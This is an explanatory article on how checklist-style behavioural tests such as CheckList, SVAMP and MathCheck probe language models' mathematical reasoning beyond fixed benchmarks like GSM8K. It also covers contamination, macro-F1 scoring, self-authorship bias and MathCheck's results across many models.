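# Checklist testing of mathematical reasoning in large language models, and whether it separates reasoning from benchmark overfitting

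## Why a score on a fixed benchmark can mislead, and what behavioural tests add

Checklist testing measures how well large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do mathematics. A tester turns one problem into a set of items by rewording it, changing its numbers, adding irrelevant facts, or turning it into a worked solution for the model to mark. The model does well only if it can handle the whole set. Researchers adapted the approach from software testing for language research in 2020, and later applied it to mathematics in a test called MathCheck.

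Models are more often tested on a fixed benchmark, a published set of questions that never changes, and scored by the share they answer correctly. Advocates of checklists say that some models score well on fixed benchmarks because they are familiar with the questions, and that a checklist reveals which models these are. Judging that claim requires understanding how a score can overstate a model's skill.

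### How a fixed benchmark works

The standard example of a fixed benchmark is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems from OpenAI. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had human writers compose the problems from scratch, about 7,500 for training and 1,319 for testing. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally, so there are 4 × 24 = 96 cookies and each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6. Every problem takes two to eight such steps, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all.

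To score a model, the tester gives it the 1,319 test problems and compares the final number in each reply with the answer key. Cobbe and colleagues pointed out that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning. Those solutions earn full marks because the steps aren't graded.

The benchmark's answer key contains mistakes. Its makers estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems have serious errors, and one of the three sample problems in their paper has a wrong answer. In that problem, Tina brings 36 sodas to a party of six, where three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. They drink 22 in total, which leaves 14. The printed solution adds an extra 3, gets 25, and gives the answer as 11. A model that answered correctly would therefore be marked wrong. An answer of 11 would very likely mean that the model had seen the key.

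The score is useful because the problems are split into a training set and a test set. Developers may train on the training set. The test set stands in for problems the model has never seen, so a high score on it should carry over to similar problems. For the same reason, the benchmark's writers avoided generating many problems from one template, a common practice in earlier datasets.

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their own results and guessed that ordinary training would need a model with 10<sup>16</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to reach 80% on GSM8K. That is more than 50,000 times the size of their largest model. *TinyGSM* (2023) passed 80% with small models, mainly by training on a large set of synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K, with Python solutions, all generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. This training raised the score of a model with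 1.3 billion parameters from 44.6% to 68.2%, and a second model, which picked the best of several attempts, supplied the rest of the gain. The 68.2% would be the same whether the small model had learned school arithmetic or only GSM8K.

### How a score gets ahead of a skill

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe two students who both score 92% on an exam. One worked through every question and the other had seen the answer key. An examiner can't tell them apart by their scores. It is even harder to tell whether a language model has seen the answers, because most developers of commercial models keep their training data secret.

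The second student's mark is a case of benchmark overfitting: a score on one benchmark that is higher than the skill on new problems of the same kind and difficulty. Its best-known cause is contamination, the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. This needs no dishonesty. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four routes:

- automatic collection of web text sweeps up the benchmark's own files;
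- blog posts and teaching materials work through the questions;
- sets of practice questions for later training include benchmark-like items;
- a developer puts the test items in on purpose to climb a leaderboard.

According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), copies of a new benchmark also spread quickly through repositories, forums and derivative datasets, so a developer who wants to keep them out of training data has trouble finding them all.

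Exact copies of test questions sometimes get past the filters meant to keep them out of training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found at least 49.5% of a logic-puzzle benchmark's test set there, despite the developers' filtering. (The Olmo team has since fixed the error.) The researchers also found near-copies, which are worded differently from a test question but pose the same task, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. The best standard filter caught 6.5% of these.

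Training a model on near-copies of some benchmark questions can also raise its score on the others. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the other half, for which the model had seen no near-copies. Accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles hardly changed. The researchers call this shallow generalization. Their evidence that the generalization is shallow is weaker than their evidence that it occurs, because the model was already close to chance on the detective puzzles before this training, and in a parallel experiment with programming problems the gain carried over to a second benchmark.

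Practice on similar questions can also raise scores a great deal. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models and found that those from after November 2023 beat older ones by 19 points on GSM8K for the same amount of training computation. When they trained every model further on the same set of about 600,000 maths problems, the gap vanished. The newer models had apparently already had more practice at this type of question. Practice can also be indirect. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their training data partly by testing which mixtures did best on benchmarks, which tunes a model towards the test even if no test question enters the data.

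Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard this as cheating, and its effect differs from that of a leak. A leaked question raises the score on that question, whereas practice raises the score on every question of the type, including new ones. A freshly written test in the same style, such as GSM1k, can therefore detect a leak but miss the effect of practice. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, ask the reader to imagine a model that has seen 3 questions in the style of GSM8K, and then one that has seen 10,000. The first may still need to do some working out to answer its next question, while the second may need little more than a familiar pattern.

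Whether that counts against the model depends on what the score is for. It doesn't matter for predicting marks on more grade-school word problems, but it makes the score weaker evidence than it appears that the model can do the same arithmetic in an unfamiliar setting. Angulo and colleagues observe that keeping the test set secret won't help, and recommend changing the questions instead. The tester chooses in advance a set of changes that don't affect the skill being tested, such as different names, different numbers or an added irrelevant clause, and reports the score before and after.

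### The checklist idea

That method is older than the dispute over GSM8K. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) borrowed it from software engineers, who have long tested programs by feeding them chosen inputs and checking the outputs without looking at the code, a practice called black-box or behavioural testing. It suits language models because outsiders usually cannot see inside commercial ones.

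Their method, CheckList, organises tests in a grid. The rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, the order of events, and robustness to typos. The columns are three types of test, and the tester tries to fill each cell. They first applied it to sentiment analysis, the task of classifying a text as positive, negative or neutral. The failure rates below are for Google's commercial service in late 2019.

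| Type of test | What the tester does | Example | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple cases with a known answer | "I didn't love the food" should come out negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Makes a change that should not matter | Swapping San Jose for Denver in a tweet about an airline should leave the verdict alone | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change that should push the answer a known way, or at least not the opposite way | Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make it more positive | 34.6% |

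All three types of test carry over to arithmetic. For the cookie problem, a minimum functionality test might be a few plain sharing sums. An invariance test could rename Beth. A directional test could double the number of batches, which should double each person's share. The second and third types need no answer key, because the tester compares two answers from the same model. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and it can be done on a large scale. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 such tests on three language models, using 36 rules about how the answers to related inputs should relate.

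Writing cases by hand is slow, so CheckList uses templates. The sentence about the food comes from the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", where each slot in braces has its own list of words or phrases. A program writes out every combination, so five negations, ten verbs and twenty things make 1,000 sentences, all with the same right answer. In mathematics the answer changes with the numbers, so the template also needs a rule for calculating it. If Beth bakes *a* batches of *b* dozen cookies for *n* people, each person gets 12*ab*/*n*. The tester must choose numbers that make this a whole number, or the new problem will be odder than the original.

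On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the Microsoft and Amazon services got every case wrong and Google's got 90.4% wrong. Two research models were each right on more than 91% of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, but both still failed simple negation tests, so what they had learned from the benchmark was narrower than how negation works.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether the method helps its users. They spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service, which had already been through many rounds of testing and customer complaints. The team thought up roughly 30 tests, had time to build about 20, and found many faults it had not known about. In a second study, 18 practitioners each had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help wrote 5.8 tests on average and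 found 2.2 faults worth fixing. Those given the list of capabilities found 5.5, and those also given the templates wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2. In this small sample, most of the benefit came from the list of capabilities.

Passing a behavioural test is less informative than failing one. When the commercial services passed some simple tests for prejudice, Ribeiro and colleagues said this showed only that the models were not unfair enough to fail those tests.

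### Forerunners in mathematics

Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, applied the idea to arithmetic within a year. They first deleted the question from each problem, leaving only the story (Jack had 8 pens, Mary had 5, Jack gave 3 to Mary). The best programs of the day still produced the expected answer for 77.7% of the problems in one popular benchmark and 64.4% in another.

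Patel and colleagues took 100 benchmark questions, called seed problems, and wrote 1,000 variants of them by hand. They named the collection SVAMP. Some variants change the question, for example to ask about Mary's pens instead of Jack's. Others change the events, change only the order of the sentences, or add an irrelevant fact. The best program scored 82.2% on the benchmark that supplied the seeds but 43.8% on SVAMP. When the researchers added some of the variants to the training data, the best score on the remaining ones rose to about 65%, which suggests that a published checklist may become less informative once models train on its problems.

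*A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) separates two faults that a single accuracy figure combines. A model should change its answer when the correct answer changes (sensitivity) and keep it when the correct answer stays the same (robustness). Replacing 12 + 13 with 10 + 15 tests robustness, because both equal 25. One version of GPT-3 changed its answer after 17% of such swaps in problems with two numbers, and after 87% in problems with three. Those figures describe models from 2022 and earlier, but the distinction still applies.

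### From consistent answers to skill

All these tests rely on the same inference. If a model has the skill, it should keep its answer when a change to the problem doesn't affect the solution, and give the new correct answer when it does. If it has only memorised familiar problems, it should get at least some of the changed ones wrong.

People on both sides of the argument ask whether models show "genuine reasoning". Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search through intermediate concepts, and think an evaluator must read the working to find it. A tester who has only the answers can check something narrower, which is whether the answers stay correct on problems that differ from those in the model's training. Evidence can count for or against "genuine reasoning" in this narrower sense. Whether mathematical ability involves more than that is a question of construct validity, the degree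 to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures.

A controlled experiment gives the inference some support. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models, of 34 to 344 million parameters, on ordinary text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Scores stayed near zero with ten copies or fewer and rose sharply at around a hundred. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell to 0.04% or less. The result is very clear but extreme, because models this small can solve almost no competition problems except from memory.

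Most real models probably have some mathematical skill and some familiarity with the benchmark. If a model can solve a share *s* of the problems unaided and has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the rest, its benchmark score is *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*. On variants with new numbers, the memorised answers are useless and the score drops to *s*. A model with *s* = 0.92 and nothing memorised gets 92% on both. A model with *s* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.8 also gets 92% on the benchmark, but only 60% on the variants. The second model can do some mathematics, but its benchmark score overstates its ability.

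That sum assumes that the variants are no harder than the originals. If an irrelevant fact makes a problem more confusing, a model with nothing memorised will lose marks too, as a pupil might. Models also make mistakes on easy problems. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised fifteen benchmarks to remove wrong and ambiguous answers, and found that the leading models of early 2025 still failed some elementary word problems. One wrong answer on one variant is therefore poor evidence of either overfitting or an inability to reason.

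It also assumes that a model loses the benefit of having seen a problem when the problem changes, which is doubtful. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) made 2,048 small four-option programming tasks whose right answers could not be worked out from the tasks themselves, so a model could know them only from training. Without that exposure, the two models in the study were right about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing. With it, they gained 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, all from memory. The gain was still 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points after a deeper change to their structure.

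Rewording a problem without changing its numbers is a weak test of whether a model has memorised the answer. Changing the numbers is a stronger test, because the memorised answer is then wrong. But a model trained on 10,000 problems of the same type may have memorised the method, in which case it will still answer correctly.

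## How MathCheck turns one problem into 24 test items

A tester can change the task as well as the problem to catch a model that has only memorised a method. *Is Your Model Really a Good Math Reasoner?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathCheck to do this. They argue that a model that understands a problem should be able to do other things with it, such as noticing that a necessary fact is missing or finding the mistake in a wrong solution.

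MathCheck is a grid of 16 cells, each combining one of four tasks with one of four versions of a problem. Only one cell, in which the model solves the original problem, repeats the ordinary benchmark test.

### The tasks and the versions

A task format is what the tester asks the model to do with a problem. MathCheck has four:

- In problem solving, the model works out the answer, as it would on GSM8K.
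- In answerable judging, it decides whether the problem gives enough information for an answer.
- In outcome judging, it reads a problem with a proposed solution and decides whether the final answer is correct.
- In process judging, it reads a problem with a wrong solution and names the step where the errors begin.

Developers already use models for some of these tasks. A model that can judge outcomes can filter machine-written training data, or supply the reward when a developer trains another model by trial and error. Researchers had also already used unanswerable problems to test whether a model thinks critically about a question or just produces something that looks like an answer.

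Outcome judging ignores the working. One geometry solution in the paper treats the diameter of a circle as a tangent, but the expected verdict is "correct" because the final answer, 40 degrees, is right. A model that rejects the solution for its bad geometry is marked wrong.

The four versions of the problem are the original and three variants that Zhou and colleagues call Problem Understanding, which rewords the problem; Irrelevant Disturbance, which adds irrelevant information; and Scenario Understanding, which keeps the situation but asks for a different quantity. In the terms of the older CheckList method, solving the original is a minimum functionality test. The first two variants are invariance tests, since the answer should stay the same. Scenario Understanding has a different answer, so it needs its own answer key.

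### The robe problem in sixteen cells

The paper's main example is a GSM8K problem about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. The question is how many bolts it takes in total, and the answer is 2 + 1 = 3. The table gives one item from each cell, with the expected response after the colon.

| Version | Problem solving | Answerable judging | Outcome judging | Process judging |
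|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 bolts of blue, half as much white: 3 | The number 2 is missing: unanswerable | The solution ends with 4 bolts: incorrect | Step 3 multiplies blue by white and gets 2: step 3 |
| Reworded | The same facts in new sentences: 3 | The number 2 is missing: unanswerable | The solution adds 2 and 1 and gets 3: correct | Step 2 uses as much white as blue, for a total of 4: step 2 |
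| Irrelevant information | A tailor considers adding 3 bolts of golden thread and decides against it: 3 | Nothing is missing: answerable | The solution ends with 300 yards: incorrect | Step 2 doubles the blue instead of halving it, for a total of 6: step 2 |
| Changed question | *x* bolts of blue, half as much white, 3 in total; find *x*: 2 | "Fewer" replaces "half that much": unanswerable | The solution ends with 2: correct | Step 3 sets up *x* − 0.5*x* = 3 and gets 6: step 3 |

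Answerable judging and outcome judging are yes/no tasks, so the full test has two items in each of their cells, one for each label. Each version of a problem therefore yields 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 items, and the four versions yield 24.

The changed question states the total, which the solver originally had to find, and replaces one of the numbers given in the original with an unknown, *x*. This tests whether a model can work backwards through the same relationship.

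None of the versions changes the numbers in the robe problem. The answer is 3 in the first three rows, so a model that has memorised it from GSM8K can reuse it there if it recognises the problem. In the outcome-judging column, the model can compare the proposed solution's final number with 3 for the same rows. A memorised answer is therefore enough for 6 of the 16 cells. It helps much less with finding a missing fact or the first wrong step, the two columns where MathCheck differs most from a test that only rewords the problem.

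The irrelevant information can also be easy to ignore, because it is sometimes labeled as irrelevant. The robe question ends with an instruction to disregard the golden thread. In the paper's geometry example, GPT-4-Turbo added a line's length to a question about angles and noted in the question that the length is irrelevant. A model that ignores these distractions might still be misled by one without such a label.

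### From 129 problems to 3,096 items

Zhou and colleagues built the text version, MathCheck-GSM, from 129 GSM8K problems. They sampled these evenly by difficulty, which they defined as the number of steps in the solution. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo then did most of the writing, in this order:

1. It rewrote each seed problem in new words, and again with irrelevant facts. Its instructions were to change as little as possible and keep the answer the same. The irrelevant facts had to suit the story and preferably include numbers.
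2. For the changed question, it took one quantity from the problem as the new answer. It also turned the old question and answer into a statement, such as that the robe takes 3 bolts in total.
3. For answerable judging, it removed a fact that the solver needs from each of the four versions. The complete version served as the answerable item.
4. For outcome judging, a language model tried to solve each version. The researchers labelled its solutions correct or incorrect by comparing the final answers with the key.
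5. For process judging, GPT-4-Turbo received a correct solution and the number of one step. It had to leave the earlier steps alone and make a small change to that step, so that it and everything after it went wrong. The number of the step is then the right answer to the item.

The 129 problems yield 3,096 items, 24 for each problem. The same procedure produced MathCheck-GEO, a set of 1,440 geometry items for models that can read diagrams. Its 60 seed problems, in English and Chinese, come from three existing benchmarks, GeoQA, UniGeo and Geometry3K.

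These items can also leak into training data. Zhou and colleagues respond that a tester can run the procedure again on other problems. This takes much less work than writing 24 items by hand, though someone still has to check the generated items.

### What the human checkers found

Three graduate students checked the output. If any one of them thought an item had failed, it counted as a failure, and the students corrected it instead of throwing it out. These are the shares that passed without correction:

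| What GPT-4-Turbo had to do | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Reword the problem | 93.02% |
| Change the question | 91.47% |
| Add irrelevant information | 86.82% |
| Make the problem unanswerable | 85.38% |
| Put an error into a chosen step | 81.40% |

Zhou and colleagues report an average of 84.61% for the whole procedure, while the plain average of the five rates is 87.6%. The two hardest jobs come up four times per seed problem and the other three only once. Weighting the rates accordingly gives 85.3%, which is closer to the published figure. Either way, around one item in seven needed repair, so skipping the human check would make the test noticeably worse.

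The paper describes the corrected dataset as entirely accurate, but a group of 24 items printed in its appendix contains a mistake. In the seed problem, Mike plays ping pong for 40 minutes, scoring 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20, for a total of 4 + 5 = 9. To make the problem unanswerable, GPT-4-Turbo deleted the number 40, which isn't needed because the problem still gives the two 20-minute periods. It also wrote that Mike's "performance" rose by 25%, which is vaguer, but the natural answer is still 9. A model that correctly calls this problem answerable is therefore marked wrong.

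In the appendix's geometry group, one of the wrong solutions to a question about an angle in a circle instead calculates Mike's ping-pong score and concludes that he got 90 points. This may be only an error in preparing the appendix. If the item is in the test, the solution is correctly labeled as wrong, but a model could identify it as wrong without using any geometry.

Some of the correctly labelled items are also easier than they should be. Deleting a number often leaves an obvious gap, as when a robe "takes bolts of blue fiber". A model could learn to do well on answerable judging by looking for units with no number in front of them, without considering which facts the solution needs. The changed version of the robe problem avoids this problem because "fewer white fiber" has no obvious gap, so the solver has to see that "fewer" is too vague to give an equation.

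### How the score works

MathCheck scores problem solving and process judging by accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. It scores the two yes/no tasks by macro-F1, which averages the model's performance on the two labels.

The calculation starts with a separate F1 score for each label. Suppose *r* items really have the label, the model gives the label *g* times, and *c* of those times it is right. Then

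F1 = 2*c* / (*g* + *r*).

A label's F1 score is high only if the model finds most of the items with that label and seldom gives it to other items. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores across all labels.

Each outcome-judging cell in MathCheck-GSM has 258 items, half of them correct solutions and half incorrect. Suppose a model always replies "correct". For that label, *c* is 129, *g* is 258 and *r* is 129, so F1 is 258/387, or 66.7%. For "incorrect", *c* is 0 and so is F1. The macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, 33.3%. A model that guesses at random gives each label about 129 times and is right about half the time, so both F1 scores and their average are about 50%.

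Both models would get 50% under plain accuracy. Macro-F1 gives them different scores, which is useful because a weak model may well approve every solution it sees. Models that guess but favour one label score in between. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) shows that random guessing scores 50 only if the model guesses the labels in their true proportions. A model that says "correct" at random 80% of the time would get about 45.

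The 33.3 score also depends on the two labels being equally common. In *The 2025 PNPL Competition* (2025), a contest that includes detecting speech in recordings, one label is much more common than the other, and always choosing it scores 45.3. MathCheck's equal split makes it easier to spot a model that favors one answer.

Process judging has a different chance level because the model must pick one of several steps. In the ping-pong group, the four wrong solutions have 4, 4, 4 and 7 steps. A model that picks a step at random would be right 25% of the time on the short ones and 14% on the long one, or 22% on average. A model could do better by learning where errors tend to be. In the robe example, the errors are in steps 3, 2, 2 and 3, so a model that always answers "step 2" would be right 50% of the time.

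In problem solving, the model has to produce a number, and a random number is almost never right. If the ping-pong solutions are typical in length, a model that guesses at everything would score about 0, 50, 50 and 22 on the four tasks, or about 31 overall. The weakest language model in the study scored 36.5, only slightly above this estimate for guessing.

The overall score is the unweighted average of the 16 cells. Solving problems makes up a quarter of the score, and solving the original benchmark problems makes up a sixteenth.

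This average does not measure whether a model is consistent on any one problem. Suppose two models are right on 90% of the items in every cell. The first gets all 24 items right on 90% of the problems and all 24 wrong on the rest. The second makes its mistakes at random, so it gets all 24 right on only about 8% of the problems (0.9<sup>24</sup> ≈ 0.08). They receive roughly the same score, but only the first fits Zhou and colleagues' idea of understanding a problem. A tester could tell the two apart by also counting the problems on which a model gets every item right.

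Test conditions differed between models. General-purpose chat models received only the instructions, while models specialised in mathematics and base models (which have not been trained to follow instructions) also received two worked examples. Open models could write at most 512 tokens (word fragments), and commercial models 1,024. A model that writes long working might run out of space before it gives its answer, and so lose the mark for a reason that has little to do with mathematics.

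### Whether GPT's authorship favours GPT

GPT-4-Turbo wrote most of the variants and is also one of the models tested. It could have an advantage if models understand their own prose more easily, or if they repeat the mistakes they made when writing the questions. Other OpenAI models might share that advantage.

Models tend to do better on tests they wrote themselves. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write mathematics tests. They divided each model's score on its own test by the average score of a group of reference models, then did the same for a human-written test. On average, the ratio was 0.103 higher on the model's own test.

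They also looked for the cause. When a model only paraphrased human questions, its ratio rose by 0.021. When it only wrote the answer key for them, the ratio rose by 0.092, because a model that gets a problem wrong while writing the key often makes the same mistake when it takes the test. If the reference models average 60%, these increases equal about 1.2 and 5.5 percentage points.

These results are fairly reassuring for MathCheck, because GPT-4-Turbo edited human problems, most answers to the solving items come from human answer keys, and people checked the rest. Labels that GPT-4-Turbo got wrong and the checkers missed are the larger danger. If it wrongly labeled the ping-pong problem unanswerable when generating the item, it may well give the same answer when tested and be marked correct.

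The bias can be much stronger in other settings. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write a translation test and grade the results. Averaged over four languages, each model came first on the test it wrote and graded. But the models wrote those texts from scratch, in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, where their range of phrases was narrow. The bias was also smaller when an independent program did the grading. MathCheck-GSM, by contrast, is in English and is scored by comparing replies with an answer key.

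Zhou and colleagues accept that there may be some bias but argue that it is too small to matter. They say human experts might be fairer but would cost too much for a large test. They also point out that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.2, just below OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo (90.9) and above its smaller GPT-4o-mini (87.2).

Their main evidence is a comparison with the cell that combines the original problems with outcome judging, where GPT-4-Turbo did not rewrite the questions.

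| Model | All 16 cells | Original problems, outcome judging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 90.9 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.3 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.7 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.5 | 82.5 |

The two GPT models lead in both columns, and only Gemini and Llama change places. GPT-4-Turbo loses the most in the second column, 2.0 points, but Gemini loses nearly as much. The comparison is limited because it sets one task against an average of four, so a model's strength at that task could hide an effect of authorship or be mistaken for one. The cell also contains machine writing, since a language model wrote the solutions that the models had to judge.

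If GPT-4-Turbo did better on its own wording, its score should drop less than other models' scores between the original problems and its rewordings. In the paper's main results, its average over the four tasks fell from 93.8 to 90.4, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell only from 92.5 to 92.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 88.0 to 90.2. These scores show no sign of an advantage from the rewording itself, which is the only kind this comparison can detect, because GPT-4-Turbo also wrote some of the items based on the original problems.

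## What MathCheck found across 43 models

Zhou and colleagues tested 26 models on the text version, MathCheck-GSM, and 17 models that can also read images on the geometry version. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and today's best are far stronger. The results still matter for the argument about overfitting because some of these models solve problems equally well but differ widely on the other three tasks.

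### Scores on the text problems

Overall scores ranged from 36.5 for ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, to 93.2 for OpenAI's o1-preview. The table shows six contrasting models and a rough estimate of the score from guessing.

| Model | Overall | Problem solving | Answerable judging | Outcome judging | Process judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 93.2 | 91.3 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 94.1 |
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 90.1 | 87.8 |
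| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.5 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 89.4 | 82.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 61.4 | 73.5 | 64.3 | 48.3 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 50.7 | 79.5 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 50.6 | 71.1 | 64.2 | 31.9 | 35.1 |
| Guessing | 31 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 22 |

Only two models in the study, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini (92.7), were reasoning models, meaning they were trained to write a long chain of working before answering. On problem solving alone, o1-preview would have come sixth. It leads overall mainly because of process judging, where it is 6.3 points ahead of GPT-4o. A reasoning model could plausibly do better on that task, since finding the first wrong step means checking the steps one by one. The order at the very top isn't very reliable, though, because each solving cell contains 129 problems, so a single problem moves the score by 0.8 points.

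Commercial and open models overlap in their scores. Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download, scored higher than GPT-4o-mini (87.2) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (86.3), and its predecessor Llama 3 70B scored 84.7. Other open models did much worse, but so did the commercial models GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku (57.5).

The best argument for the extra tasks is that they separate models with similar problem-solving scores. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Phi-3-Medium scored 90.1, 90.1 and 89.7 on problem solving, but 87.2, 84.7 and 72.0 overall. Claude 3 Haiku did slightly better than the larger Claude 3 Sonnet on problem solving (79.7 against 77.9), but scored 17.5 points lower overall.

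### Changing the task and changing the problem

Most of the variation within a model's results comes from the task. On average across the 26 models, a model's scores on its best and worst tasks differ by 19.5 points, while its scores on its best and worst versions of the problem differ by 8.6. The task gap is larger for every model except o1-preview and Llama 3 8B.

The versions also differ in how much harm they do. Compared with the original problems, and averaged over all four tasks, the models lost:

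- 1.0 point when the problem was reworded;
- 5.5 points when it contained irrelevant information;
- 6.8 points when it asked a different question.

Eight of the 26 models scored higher on the reworded problems than on the originals. If their scores had depended heavily on the exact wording of GSM8K, rewording should have lowered them. These models may still have memorised answers, which they could recall even when the problems were reworded.

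The two gaps are not quite comparable, because the tasks have different scoring rules, different scores for guessing and probably different difficulty. Even a model with perfectly even skills would therefore show some gap between tasks. A small gap isn't always a good sign either. Zhou and colleagues find that most general-purpose models score about the same in every cell, and take this as support for their view that a model that understands a problem can handle related tasks. They cite the Mixtral series as an example, but Mixtral 8x7B Instruct's scores were consistent rather than high, between 56.0 and 63.9 on all four tasks. They also cite the GPT series, although GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 25 points lower on outcome judging than on solving.

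The researchers also grouped the problems by the number of steps in the solution and tested four models on each group. Accuracy on the original problems fluctuated with no clear trend, while the overall MathCheck score fell steadily as solutions got longer. They conclude that the checklist better captures the skill that harder problems need. Sample size may explain some of the difference. The 129 problems are spread evenly over solutions of two to eight steps, so the groups with two, three and four steps have only about 18 problems each, and one problem moves their solving scores by more than 5 points. The last group, with five or more steps, has about 74 problems, so one problem moves its score by about 1.4 points. The overall score uses 24 items per problem, so it is bound to be smoother. Longer solutions also give the model more steps to choose from in process judging, which lowers the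 score for guessing.

### What training on solutions did to judging

Zhou and colleagues also compared specialised mathematics models with their base models. DeepSeek-Math-7B comes in a base version, an Instruct version trained further on worked solutions, and an RL version that then went through reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). MetaMath is Meta's Llama 2 70B trained further on a large set of generated problems and solutions.

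| Model | Problem solving | Answerable judging | Outcome judging | Process judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B Base | 49.8 | 51.5 | 44.0 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B Instruct | 70.0 | 64.8 | 40.4 | 25.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B RL | 79.5 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 28.1 |
| Llama 2 70B Base | 29.2 | 48.8 | 42.4 | 41.3 |
| MetaMath 70B | 70.0 | 35.7 | 45.3 | 31.6 |

The RL version of DeepSeek-Math scored 29.7 points higher on problem solving than the base version, but none of its judging scores differed by more than 2.7 points. MetaMath gained 40.8 points on solving but lost 13.1 on answerable judging and 9.7 on process judging. Zhou and colleagues infer that training only on solutions is the wrong way to improve mathematical reasoning, and they recommend more varied mathematical data.

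This is the most striking result in the study, and it is easy to read too much into it. The solving score averages all four versions of each problem, so the gain cannot come only from memorised originals. Even if DeepSeek-Math RL solved every original, it must have averaged at least 72.7% on the three variants to reach 79.5. The base version can't have averaged more than 66.4% on them, even if it solved no originals at all. For MetaMath the same sums give at least 60% after training and at most 38.9% before. Both models got better at solving problems with new wording, added distractions or a different question. (MetaMath had probably practised some of this, since Zhou and colleagues cite the MetaMath paper as an earlier example of reversing a problem.)

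The training taught a narrow task, but its effect extended beyond the original questions. The failure at judging solutions shows that a model can solve problems well and still be a poor judge of solutions, which matters if a developer wants to use it as a grader. This failure isn't evidence of benchmark overfitting, because judging solutions is a different task from solving new problems of the same kind.

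DeepSeek-Math's training didn't destroy an ability to judge either, because the base version's scores of 51.5, 44.0 and 30.8 were already close to those for guessing. The Instruct version improved by 13.3 points on answerable judging, but reinforcement learning then removed the gain. One possible reason is that practice problems normally have an answer, so a model rewarded for finding one gets no practice at replying that there isn't any.

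The low judging scores may have more mundane explanations. A specialised model may have become worse at following other instructions, so it solves the problem when asked to judge a solution. Or it may understand the instruction but nearly always give the same verdict. MetaMath seems to do this on answerable judging, where its score of 35.7 is close to the 33.3 it would get by always giving the same answer. DeepSeek-Math RL's 45.1 on outcome judging is about what a model would get by giving one label 80% of the time and the other 20%, regardless of the solution. Macro-F1 can't distinguish a habit like this from a failure to understand the problem. Counting how often each model gave each label, and how often it gave no verdict, would help a good deal in telling these explanations apart.

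A habit of answering "correct" or "answerable" can't explain the process-judging scores, because in that task the model has to name a step. DeepSeek-Math RL scored near the guessing level on that task too. A general loss of instruction-following might still explain the results.

Only the base and mathematics models had worked examples in their prompts, which further complicates the results. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues tried five ways of prompting GPT-3.5-Turbo, and asking it to work step by step, without examples, was among the best. Adding examples generally made the results worse, particularly on outcome and process judging. From the replies, Zhou and colleagues found that the examples had led the model to shorten its working.

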